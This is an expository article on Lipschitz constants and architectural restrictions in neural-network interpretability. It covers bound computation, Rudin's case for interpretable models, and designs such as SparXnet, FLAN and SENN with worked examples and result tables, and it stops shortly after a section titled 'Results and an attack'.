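# Architectural restrictions and the Lipschitz condition in neural network interpretability

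## Networks, explanations and the Lipschitz constant

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained neural network produces the outputs it does. Researchers disagree about how much they must assume about a network's design to trust an explanation of it. Some restrict the design so that people can follow what the network does. Others build whatever performs best and then study the finished network from outside or inside. A third group restricts only how fast the output may change as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, measures this maximum rate, and much of the disagreement depends on how it behaves in deep networks.

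### Layers, weights and gradients

The simplest kind of neural network, a feedforward network, passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. For an image, the list might hold the brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to every number that results. Training adjusts the weights and biases. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. With $K$ layers, the last of them without an activation, the network computes

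$$f(x) = W_K\,\rho\big(W_{K-1}\cdots\rho(W_1x+b_1)\cdots+b_{K-1}\big)+b_K,$$

where $\rho$ is the activation, the $W$s are the weight matrices and the $b$s are the biases.

A network's architecture is its fixed arrangement of layers, connections and operations, as distinct from its learned weights. An architectural restriction is any limit that designers place on the architecture or the weights before or during training. An unrestricted network is one built and trained for performance alone, with no limits added for interpretability.

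A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. Each unit is either on, passing its number along, or off, passing zero. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is one linear function. When a unit switches, the input has crossed into a neighbouring region with a different linear function, and the two functions agree at the border. The number of regions can be very large. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ for $\ell$ layers, $n$ units per hidden layer and $d$ inputs.

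The gradient of an output lists how fast that output changes as each input increases and the others stay fixed. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant inside each region and can jump at the borders.

### Attributions, stability and faithfulness

An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. The oldest method uses the gradient itself as the attribution, which produces a saliency map. For an image classifier, the bright pixels in this map are those where a small change would most affect the class score. Other methods, such as LIME and SHAP, alter the input, run the network again and infer the scores from its outputs. All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a network after training without changing it.

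An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs, and faithful if its explanations match what the network computes.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned stability into a measurement. For an input $x$ they searched a small neighbourhood for the input $x'$ that maximises

$$\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|},$$

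where $e$ is the list of attribution scores. A large ratio means that a small step in the input changes the explanation a lot. In one test they explained an image classifier's verdict on a photograph of a bull mastiff, then found a nearly indistinguishable version of the photograph for which the saliency map looked very different. The classifier's confidence had moved from 0.7308 to 0.7307. Across their experiments the methods that alter the input were generally less stable than those that use gradients.

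When an explanation changes sharply between similar inputs, the explanation method is sometimes at fault, but the cause can also be the network. If the network responds differently to two neighbouring inputs, a faithful explanation has to differ too. An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but uninformative. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the case of a classifier that relies partly on background noise. They think its explanation should probably include the noisy pixels if the purpose is to debug the model, but should leave them out if the purpose is to understand the phenomenon being modelled. Stability and faithfulness can therefore conflict, most of all when the network's own behaviour changes abruptly, which is a reason to examine the network as well as the explainer.

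### The Lipschitz constant and its variants

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|\quad\text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is Euclidean length unless stated otherwise. If a function has $L=3$, its output changes by at most three times the change in its input. For a network with a single output, $L$ is also the maximum length of the gradient over all inputs, so it limits how large a saliency map can get.

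The local Lipschitz constant is the same bound, required to hold only for inputs near a given point. It can be far smaller than the global one, since a function may be steep in one place and nearly flat in another. The ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used is local, which is appropriate because very different inputs, such as photographs of a dog and a bus, need not receive similar explanations.

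A separate condition applies to the gradient. The gradient is Lipschitz if some finite $\beta$ satisfies

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\|\le \beta\,\|x-y\|\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

The constant $L$ limits how steep a function is, while $\beta$ limits how quickly its gradient changes. Neither condition implies the other. On the real line, $x^2$ has a Lipschitz gradient with $\beta=2$ but no finite $L$, because its slope grows without limit. ReLU has $L=1$ but no finite $\beta$. For any $t>0$, its slope is 0 at $-t$ and 1 at $t$, so the slope changes by 1 over a distance of $2t$, and the ratio $1/(2t)$ grows without limit as $t$ shrinks. The same happens wherever the gradient of a ReLU network jumps. Since a saliency map is a gradient, its stability depends on $\beta$, and a small $L$ does not guarantee a finite $\beta$.

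### Why every finite ReLU network has a constant

When one function feeds another, their constants multiply. If $f$ has constant $L_f$ and $g$ has constant $L_g$, then

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\|\le L_g\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L_g L_f\,\|x-y\|.$$

Now apply this to a layer. The biases cancel when one output is subtracted from the other, which leaves $W(x-y)$. The most that a matrix can stretch any vector is its spectral norm, written $\|W\|$ and equal to its largest singular value. ReLU contributes a factor of 1. Multiplying through all the layers gives the product bound, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out along with its extensions:

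$$L(f)\le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_K\|.$$

The product of finitely many matrices with finite entries is finite, so every finite ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant. The same is true with most other activations. In the same review, the constant is ¼ for the sigmoid, 1 for tanh and about 1.13 for GELU, and a layer with a skip connection, which adds its input to its output, has a constant at most one greater than that of the part it skips. Attention layers, which language models use, are the important exception because they need not have a finite constant.

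### A worked example

The product bound can be badly wrong, and a network with two hidden units is enough to show it. Consider the block

$$B(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

If $x$ is positive, the first term is $x$ and the second is 0. If $x$ is negative, the first term is 0 and the second is $-x$, so the difference is again $x$. The block therefore returns its input unchanged, and its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

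As a network, the block has the weight matrices

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

each with spectral norm $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}=\sqrt2$. The product bound is $\sqrt2\times\sqrt2=2$, twice the truth. Stack ten such blocks and the network still computes $x$, with a constant of 1, while the bound has grown to $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Merging the matrices that meet between blocks doesn't help. The merged matrix $W_1W_2$ has norm 2, exactly the product of the two norms.

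Passing the number 3 through one block shows where the error comes from. $W_1$ maps it to $(3,-3)$, which has length $3\sqrt2$, so the first matrix stretches it by the full $\sqrt2$. ReLU then sets the second entry to zero, leaving $(3,0)$, which has length 3. $W_2$ would stretch this vector by $\sqrt2$ if it pointed along $(1,-1)$, but it doesn't, and the output is 3. The product bound includes both factors of $\sqrt2$ but ignores the shrinkage between them.

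The bound is also loose for trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) point out in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that it is exact only if every activation layer carries the most-stretched direction of one matrix onto the most-stretched direction of the next. They show that in an idealised case, with random directions and one dominant direction per matrix, each activation layer makes the bound too large by a factor of about $\pi$. A network with five weight layers has four activation layers between them, so the bound is nearly 100 times too large.

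They also trained small ReLU networks on data with two inputs, where a search over a fine grid comes close to the true constant:

| Weight layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

SeqLip, their own improvement, accounts for the misalignment between each pair of neighbouring layers. Its estimate is closer, but at ten layers it is still more than a hundred times too high.

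### A finite constant and a small, known one

Having a finite Lipschitz constant is an easy condition to meet. Every ReLU network has one, so requiring it excludes none of them. Requiring a provably small constant is a real restriction, but the two conditions are easy to confuse because both are called "Lipschitz".

Scaman and Virmaux computed a product bound of $3.62\times10^7$ for AlexNet, an early image classifier. The bound is valid but has no practical use, because it allows an input change of length one ten-millionth to move the output by more than 3.

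Whether a Lipschitz constant is small also depends on the scale of the outputs. Dividing a classifier's final scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network whose constant is 1 and which makes the same decisions as the original. If the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, no input change shorter than $m/(\sqrt2L)$ can alter the decision. Rescaling shrinks $m$ and $L$ by the same factor, so this distance stays the same.

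The ten-block stack shows how the restriction can change the function a network computes. Suppose a designer wants a provable constant of 1 and gets it in the most direct way, by scaling every weight matrix down to norm 1. The product bound falls to 1, but each block now returns $x/2$, and the stack returns $x/1{,}024$. The original function already had a constant of 1, but with these layers, making that easy to prove meant losing the function. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks, which have a constant of at most 1 by construction, choose their layers to avoid this kind of loss.

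### Computing and estimating the constant

The alternative is to train the network without architectural restrictions and compute its Lipschitz constant afterwards. Scaman and Virmaux proved that exact computation is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two weight layers, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P equals NP. The difficulty is finding which pattern of active and inactive units gives the steepest slope, because the number of possible patterns can grow exponentially with the number of units.

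Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) showed that, for two non-Euclidean measures of distance, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer even within a factor close to the number of inputs, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard logical satisfiability problems are. Froese and colleagues find that, under the same hypothesis, the naive method of checking every linear region is essentially the best possible in the worst case.

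Limiting a network to few inputs does not make its Lipschitz constant easy to compute either. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that the problem is hard even for ReLU networks with a single input. The proof divides a line into intervals, one for each assignment of true and false to a set of variables, and gives each interval a slope proportional to the number of logical clauses that its assignment satisfies. Finding the steepest slope therefore amounts to finding the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once, which is a known hard problem.

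Restricting a network to be convex makes its minimum easy to find, but Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) prove in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that the exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant is hard to compute even for a convex network with one hidden layer and all its output weights equal to 1. If length is instead measured by adding up absolute values, Froese and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for computing the constant of a convex network.

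These are worst-case results, so methods can still do well on particular networks. Sampling the gradient at many points takes little computation, but it gives only a lower bound, because the steepest point may lie between the samples, and a guarantee needs an upper bound. The standard baseline is LipSDP, which uses the fact that the slope of an activation such as ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. It expresses this as an inequality for each unit, combines the inequalities across all layers into one large matrix condition, and searches for the smallest bound that the condition certifies. The bounds are often tight, but the matrix grows with depth and the problem soon becomes impractical to solve.

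ECLipsE splits the large problem into a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so computation grows only linearly with depth. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and a faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, typically gives looser ones.

Even LipSDP gives a loose bound on the ten-block stack. Its certificate holds for any activation with slopes between 0 and 1, including the identity function. If the identity replaces ReLU, each block computes $x-(-x)=2x$, so the stack computes $1{,}024x$. A bound that is valid for both networks therefore cannot be lower than 1,024. To give a tighter bound, a method has to use information about which units are on.

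*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes a local bound by tracking the range of values that can reach each unit from a chosen neighbourhood of inputs. If those values are all positive, a ReLU unit's slope is exactly 1, and if they are all negative, it is exactly 0. For inputs between 2 and 4, one unit in each layer of the stack is always on and the other is always off, so the method gives the correct bound of 1.

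In their experiments, a randomly generated 30-layer network had a product bound of $3.07\times10^{10}$, while its gradient at the chosen input had length 0.0015. As they shrank the neighbourhood, the certified local bound fell until it was close to that length. This network is an extreme case because its weights were untrained and its output was almost flat around the chosen input. Its global constant may well be much larger than 0.0015. On a four-layer digit classifier that they had trained to be smooth, the local bounds certified a distance 6.14 times larger on average than the product bound did, which is probably a better guide to what a user would gain on a small, well-behaved network.

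The largest networks in these tests had 70 layers of at most 120 units, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work. Researchers can therefore train small feedforward networks without restriction and still obtain a useful bound on the Lipschitz constant near a given input. For larger networks, the surer way to bound the constant is to build the network so that the constant cannot exceed a chosen value.

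## The case for restricting the form of the network

Building a Lipschitz bound into a network is one kind of architectural restriction. An older approach restricts the form of the function by limiting how many terms it has, which inputs may interact, and how the terms combine. Its supporters want people to be able to understand the model by reading it, without a separate explanation.

### Interpretable models in place of explanations

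The best-known argument for this view is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in May 2019. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. She calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain. Such constraints include sparsity, which keeps the number of terms small, and monotonicity, which forces the output to rise whenever a given input rises.

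Her main objection to post-hoc methods is that their explanations can be unfaithful to the original model. Many of these methods fit a second, simpler model to the original's outputs. If the two models matched on every input, the simpler one could replace the original. If they match on 90% of inputs, the simpler model misrepresents the original on the other 10%, and users can't tell which explanations to distrust.

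Two models can produce the same outputs from different features, so matching a model's outputs isn't enough to show which features it uses. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can match the scores of one that doesn't.

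Saliency maps show which parts of an image affect the network's output, but not how the network uses those parts. Rudin reproduces two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

The faithfulness objection is strong against substitute models but weaker against attributions in general. A gradient leaves out most of what a network does, but it accurately measures how the output responds to very small changes in the input.

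Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, particularly for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of prior arrests. People usually defend opaque models as more accurate, but on such data, deep networks and simple classifiers often perform about equally well after careful preprocessing. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City from records going back to the 1890s, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved performance significantly.

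Her central example is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

$$\text{fraction misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

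With a penalty of $\lambda=0.01$ per rule, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the exact minimum of the penalized error is hard in general, but CORELS found it for this dataset in under a minute. The resulting rules have true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs independently, about 73% of forms contain at least one error, since $1-0.99^{130}\approx0.73$.

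This comparison has limited relevance to neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The example therefore shows that courts can do without a secret formula. A deep network that classifies images is opaque because of its complexity, and publishing its weights would not make it interpretable. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

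She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule that would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models take more expert time and computation to build, and that too broad a rule could drive companies away from useful work. She had worked on many high-stakes problems in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not yet found one that needed a black box.

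### The argument from AI safety

Some researchers want restrictions for a separate reason. They want developers to find out, before deploying a system, whether it could cause a catastrophe and might try to. Tests in simulated situations can't settle this, because real situations are different, partly as a result of the system changing them. Developers would need to understand the network's algorithm well enough to predict its behaviour on untested inputs.

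A network trained only for performance may not be understandable, and people may be unable to design a capable, transparent system by hand. The proposal is therefore to keep ordinary training but add a regulariser, a term in the training objective that penalises networks for being hard to understand. Its supporters expect this to reduce performance only slightly, because deep networks often do well under constraints. Some researchers have confined a network's weights to a random low-dimensional subspace and still found good solutions. Others have argued that many models perform about equally well on the same problem, so some of them may be interpretable. Researchers have also experimented with a training penalty that keeps a network close to a small decision tree.

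Critics find this evidence weak. The subspace has to be random, and using fewer units does not work as well, so the result may have little to do with human understanding. A large set of good models need not contain an interpretable one. The decision trees did well on simple tasks, but when the task was to recognise a class of speech sounds, the tree had an AUC of about 0.75 and the network about 0.95. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The critics have the same objection to Rudin's evidence. They agree that people should use interpretable models for simple, low-dimensional problems, but doubt that the same holds for images or speech.

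Understanding a network also takes work, even if its structure is orderly. By one rough estimate, training an image classifier cost $50 in computing, while understanding one cost $2.5 million, for about ten person-years of research. Supporters reply that later attempts would be cheaper because researchers have learned what to look for. They grant that the existing results are only suggestive, but argue that the lack of success so far is weak evidence against the approach because few people have tried to train networks for transparency. Networks with restricted forms offer more direct evidence, since researchers have built them and measured their accuracy.

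### Additive models

The starting point for most of these designs is the linear model,

$$f(x)=\theta_0+\theta_1x_1+\cdots+\theta_Nx_N.$$

In a linear model, each coefficient gives the effect of one feature, and that effect is the same for every input. A reader can therefore consider the features one at a time and predict how changing any of them will affect the output.

An additive model keeps the sum but replaces each straight line with a curve:

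$$f(x)=\beta+f_1(x_1)+\cdots+f_N(x_N).$$

Statisticians have used models of this kind since the 1980s. In a neural additive model each curve is a small neural network, and in an explainable boosting machine the curves come from decision trees. A reader can see the whole model by plotting every curve.

The price is that the effect of one feature can't depend on another. Every additive function of two features satisfies

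$$f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)=0,$$

because each curve's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For the product $x_1x_2$ the same expression equals 1, so no additive model can compute a product, however large its networks are. Designers can add terms for chosen pairs of features, but they have to choose the pairs.

Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees*, restrict the additive form further. Their network, SparXnet, computes

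$$F(x)=\beta+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\,f_k\Big(\sum_u W^k_u x_u\Big),$$

where each $f_k$ is a network with a single input. For each $k$, a softmax function makes the weights $W^k_u$ positive and makes them add up to 1. Lowering a temperature parameter during training pushes one weight in each group towards 1 and the rest towards 0, so that each $f_k$ ends up reading one feature. The user chooses $K$, and the result is a short list of features with a curve for each.

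In one test, Ledent and Liu hid a single informative feature among five noisy ones. SparXnet found it in every run, and its mean squared error on new data was 0.0054, against 0.4207 for a fully connected network of the same depth. They then compared AUC on six real datasets:

| Dataset | Fully connected | Neural additive | Logistic regression | XGBoost | SparXnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.887 | 0.900 | 0.854 | 0.924 | 0.899 |
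| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.645 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Credit risk | 0.893 | 0.849 | 0.851 | 0.949 | 0.910 |
| Customer churn | 0.754 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.838 | 0.832 |
| Heart disease | 0.874 | 0.546 | 0.945 | 0.950 | 0.853 |
| Recidivism | 0.668 | 0.669 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.703 |

Ledent and Liu write that SparXnet is among the top three on every dataset, but it comes fourth on heart disease. It beats the fully connected network on five of the six datasets. XGBoost, an opaque ensemble of decision trees, beats SparXnet on all six, though twice by only 0.006. Logistic regression, a linear model, beats it on four. These results support Rudin's claim about tables of meaningful features, but they give little reason to prefer a restricted network to a linear model.

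The neural additive model scores 0.546 on heart disease, barely above chance, probably because something went wrong in training. Its additive form can't be the cause, since an additive model can represent any linear model, and logistic regression, which is linear, scores 0.945.

In SparXnet, the Lipschitz condition limits how much training data is needed. Ledent and Liu prove that the number of training examples needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best loss this form allows grows roughly as $KL^2/\epsilon^2$, where $L$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of each curve. This number depends only logarithmically on the total number of features, and it doesn't depend on the size of the networks $f_k$. The proof relies on the fact that a function of one variable with a bounded slope can't be very complicated. Requiring $L$ to be finite is a very mild assumption, as Ledent and Liu say, but the guarantee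 is useful only when $L$ is small, because a tenfold increase in $L$ multiplies the required data by a hundred.

According to the SparXnet paper, the model's softmax weights do not always select a single feature. A curve's input is then a mixture of features, which can make the model more accurate but harder to interpret. SparXnet is meant for small tables. Other recent work applies restrictions to language models by forcing most weights to zero or by passing predictions through named concepts.

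### Adding a network after the sum

FLAN, short for Feature-wise Latent Additive Network, tries to allow interactions while still processing each feature separately. Nguyen, Vasilaki and Rodríguez Martínez (2021), in *It's FLAN time! Summing feature-wise latent representations for interpretability*, define it as

$$f(x)=\psi\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i(x_i)\Big).$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a network that turns one feature into a vector $z_i$ with $D$ entries. FLAN adds these vectors and passes the sum to another network, $\psi$, which makes the prediction. For images each feature is a square patch, and for text it is a word.

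Nguyen and colleagues estimate the effect of a single feature by applying $\psi$ to its vector alone, and they score the feature's importance by the vector's length $\|z_i\|$. They also compare inputs by finding nearest neighbours among the summed vectors.

The added network $\psi$ removes the restriction that made additive models readable. For positive inputs, let $\phi_i(x_i)=\log x_i$ and $\psi(z)=e^z$. The FLAN then computes $e^{\log x_1+\log x_2}=x_1x_2$, the product that no additive model can represent. If $x_2=10$ and $x_1$ rises from 1 to 2, the output rises by 10, but applying $\psi$ to the first vector alone gives a rise of only 1. When $x_1=1$, its vector is zero, so its importance score is 0 even though doubling $x_1$ would double the output.

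In fact the form excludes no continuous function. Nguyen and colleagues appeal to the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which states that any continuous function of $N$ variables on a bounded box has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{q=0}^{2N}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_{q,i}(x_i)\Big),$$

where every $\Phi_q$ and $\phi_{q,i}$ is a continuous function of one variable. To write this as a FLAN, let $\phi_i(x_i)$ be the list of the $2N+1$ numbers $\phi_{0,i}(x_i),\dots,\phi_{2N,i}(x_i)$. Adding the lists gives the inner sums, and $\psi$ applies $\Phi_q$ to entry $q$ and adds the results. A FLAN with $D=2N+1$ can therefore express any continuous function.

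A simpler construction needs only $D=N$. Let $\phi_i$ place $x_i$ in position $i$ of a list and put zeros everywhere else. The lists add up to the original input $x$, and $\psi$ can be any network, so the separate processing does nothing and the whole model is an unrestricted network.

In a later talk, *Constrained Neural Networks for increased transparency*, Nguyen (2022) accepts that users can read a FLAN like an additive model only approximately. FLAN gives up exact separation of the features in exchange for accuracy on complex data.

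The quality of the approximation depends partly on the Lipschitz constant $L$ of $\psi$. Removing feature $i$'s vector from the sum changes the output by at most $L\|z_i\|$. Nguyen and colleagues infer that a feature with a vector near zero contributes nothing, and they also note that $\psi$ is Lipschitz because it is a neural network. But if $L=1{,}000$, a feature with $\|z_i\|=0.01$ can still change the output by 10.

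The lengths are also partly arbitrary. Adding a constant vector to $\phi_1$ and subtracting it at the start of $\psi$ leaves the function unchanged, but it can move the first feature from least to most important in the ranking. Dividing every $\phi_i$ by 1,000 and multiplying by 1,000 inside $\psi$ preserves the ranking but makes every vector 1,000 times shorter and $L$ 1,000 times larger. A short vector is therefore informative only if $L$ is also known.

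The accuracy results follow the same division between tables and harder data. AUC is the measure for the first three rows below, and percentage accuracy for the rest:

| Dataset | FLAN | Conventional network | Best in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| Adult income | 0.880 | 0.874 | 0.893 |
| Heart disease | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.950 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.05 | 99.2 | 99.84 |
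| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.41 | 94.5 | 99.0 |
| CUB (bird species) | 71.53 | 84.5 | 91.3 |
| AG News (news topics) | 91.2 | 93.8 | 95.6 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 85.2 | 86.5 | 96.8 |

The conventional network is a feedforward network for the tables, a ResNet for the images and an LSTM for the text. FLAN is close to it in performance on everything except birds, where it trails by 13 percentage points. That gap may overstate how much the restriction reduces performance, because the other bird classifiers were first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. FLAN used only some layers of such a network to process each patch, so it had to learn how the patches fit together from about 11,700 photographs.

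FLAN reached 100% accuracy on its training data, so its form was flexible enough to fit those examples. But what it learned about interactions generalized less well to new examples. A restricted form can make some functions harder to learn from limited data, even when it excludes no function.

ProtoPNet, another interpretable design, compares parts of an image with learned prototypes. It did better on the same birds, with 84.8% accuracy, slightly above the ResNet's. This supports Rudin's more modest claim about images, although the best model in the comparison scored 6.5 points higher than ProtoPNet.

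The evidence on FLAN's explanations is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues compared the vector lengths with three gradient-based attributions, using an error score that rises when a method assigns importance to features that have no influence, or assigns none to features that do. On MNIST, FLAN's error was 483, against 1.83 for integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path of inputs. They attribute the high error to the patches, since every pixel in a patch must get the same score. But on a protein-binding dataset without patches, FLAN's error was still 52.89, while the other three scored between 23 and 26. FLAN did best on the same dataset in another test, which removes important features and measures how unpredictable the output becomes.

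### Letting the coefficients vary

A self-explaining neural network, or SENN, relaxes the linear model in another place. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keep the sum of coefficients times features but let the coefficients depend on the input:

$$f(x)=\theta(x)^{\mathsf T}x.$$

A large network computes the coefficients $\theta(x)$. Single pixels mean little to people, so the model replaces the raw features with a short list of concepts $h(x)$, such as pen strokes in a handwritten digit. Its output is $f(x)=\theta(x)^{\mathsf T}h(x)$, and the explanation of that output consists of the concept values and their coefficients.

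Their full definition lets any suitable function $g$, and not only a sum, combine the $k$ products of a coefficient and its concept. It requires five properties:

- **P1.** $g$ is monotone and additively separable, so the terms do not interact inside it.
- **P2.** Raising any one term never lowers the output.
- **P3.** $\theta$ is locally difference-bounded by $h$.
- **P4.** Each $h_i(x)$ is an interpretable representation of the input.
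- **P5.** The number of concepts, $k$, is small.

P3 means that for every input $x_0$ there are numbers $\delta>0$ and $L$ such that

$$\|\theta(x)-\theta(x_0)\|\le L\,\|h(x)-h(x_0)\|\quad\text{whenever } \|x-x_0\|<\delta.$$

It resembles a local Lipschitz condition, except that it measures the change in the concepts instead of the change in the input. In the experiments, $g$ adds the terms.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that, without further constraints, $\theta(x)^{\mathsf T}x$ is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no easier to interpret. The form in fact covers every function with $f(0)=0$. For $x\ne0$, set

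$$\theta(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\|x\|^2}\,x,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \theta(x)^{\mathsf T}x=\frac{f(x)}{\|x\|^2}\,\|x\|^2=f(x).$$

At $x=0$ any coefficients will do, and a constant offset takes care of functions with $f(0)\neq0$.

These coefficients can be useless as an explanation. For example, if $f(x)=x_1$ and the input is $(1,3)$, the output is 1 and $\|x\|^2=10$, so the coefficients are 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying them by the features attributes 0.1 of the output to $x_1$ and 0.9 to $x_2$, even though the function doesn't depend on $x_2$.

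Even with one feature, a coefficient need not behave like a slope. The function $f(x)=\sin(100x)$ has the required form with $\theta(x)=\sin(100x)/x$. At $x=1$ the coefficient is about −0.51, so a reader who treats it as a slope would expect a small increase in $x$ to lower the output. The true slope is $100\cos(100)\approx86.2$, so the output rises, at a rate about 170 times the size of the coefficient.

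P3 does not rule this out. When $h(x)=x$, it becomes a local Lipschitz condition on $\theta$, and the constant $L$ can be as large as necessary and can differ from point to point. The coefficient $\sin(100x)/x$, set to 100 at $x=0$, satisfies this condition. So does every $\theta$ that a ReLU network computes, since every finite ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant.

### What the gradient penalty restricts

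In practice, the restriction on $\theta$ comes from a penalty that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add to the training objective, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets its strength:

$$\big\|\nabla f(x)-J_h(x)^{\mathsf T}\theta(x)\big\|.$$

Here $J_h$ is the Jacobian of $h$, the matrix of partial derivatives of each concept with respect to each input. If $\theta$ were constant, $\nabla f$ would equal $J_h^{\mathsf T}\theta$, so the penalty measures how far the network is from behaving like a linear model of its concepts.

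With $h(x)=x$, the matrix $J_h$ is the identity. Differentiating $f(x)=\sum_j\theta_j(x)x_j$ with the product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\theta_i(x)+\sum_j x_j\frac{\partial\theta_j}{\partial x_i},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla f(x)=\theta(x)+J_\theta(x)^{\mathsf T}x.$$

Subtracting $\theta(x)$ leaves a penalty of $\|J_\theta(x)^{\mathsf T}x\|$. For $\sin(100x)$ at $x=1$, the penalty is about 86.7, which is the gap between the true slope and the coefficient. The penalty therefore strongly discourages the example that P3 allowed.

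When this penalty is zero on raw features, $\theta(x)=\nabla f(x)$, so a SENN's explanation is its own saliency map. The penalty is therefore mainly a condition on faithfulness, since it makes the coefficients match the slopes of $f$.

Requiring zero penalty everywhere would be very restrictive. Follow the output along the line from the origin through $x$, at the points $tx$ with $t>0$. Its rate of change is

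$$\frac{d}{dt}f(tx)=\nabla f(tx)^{\mathsf T}x=\theta(tx)^{\mathsf T}x=\frac{f(tx)}{t},$$

which means that the ratio $f(tx)/t$ stays constant along the line. That ratio equals $\theta(tx)^{\mathsf T}x$. If $\theta$ is continuous, it approaches $\theta(0)^{\mathsf T}x$ as $t$ shrinks to zero, and therefore $f(x)=\theta(0)^{\mathsf T}x$. The network is an ordinary linear model. Raising $\lambda$ thus moves a SENN on raw features from an unrestricted network towards a linear one.

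However, training computes the penalty only at the training examples. Let $\theta(x)$ be −1 below −0.001 and 1 above 0.001, and let it rise linearly in between. Outside this narrow interval, the coefficient is constant, the penalty is zero and the network computes $|x|$. Few training examples are likely to fall inside the interval, so the average penalty stays near zero. Yet the explanation, though faithful on both sides of the interval, is unstable across it, because the coefficient rises from −1 to 1 between two almost identical inputs, with a local Lipschitz constant of 1,000.

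### Results and an attack

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on the problems Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.11% with no penalty to 98.7% with the strongest penalty. On COMPAS data, their network reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. A moderate penalty often improved accuracy, probably because it also reduced overfitting. These are small problems, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola left larger images, speech and language to future work.

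They measured stability with the same kind of ratio as in their earlier tests of post-hoc methods. SENN was substantially more stable than LIME, SHAP and the gradient-based methods they tested. For explanations in terms of raw features, this is good evidence that the penalty helps in practice, even though it is not enforced between training examples.

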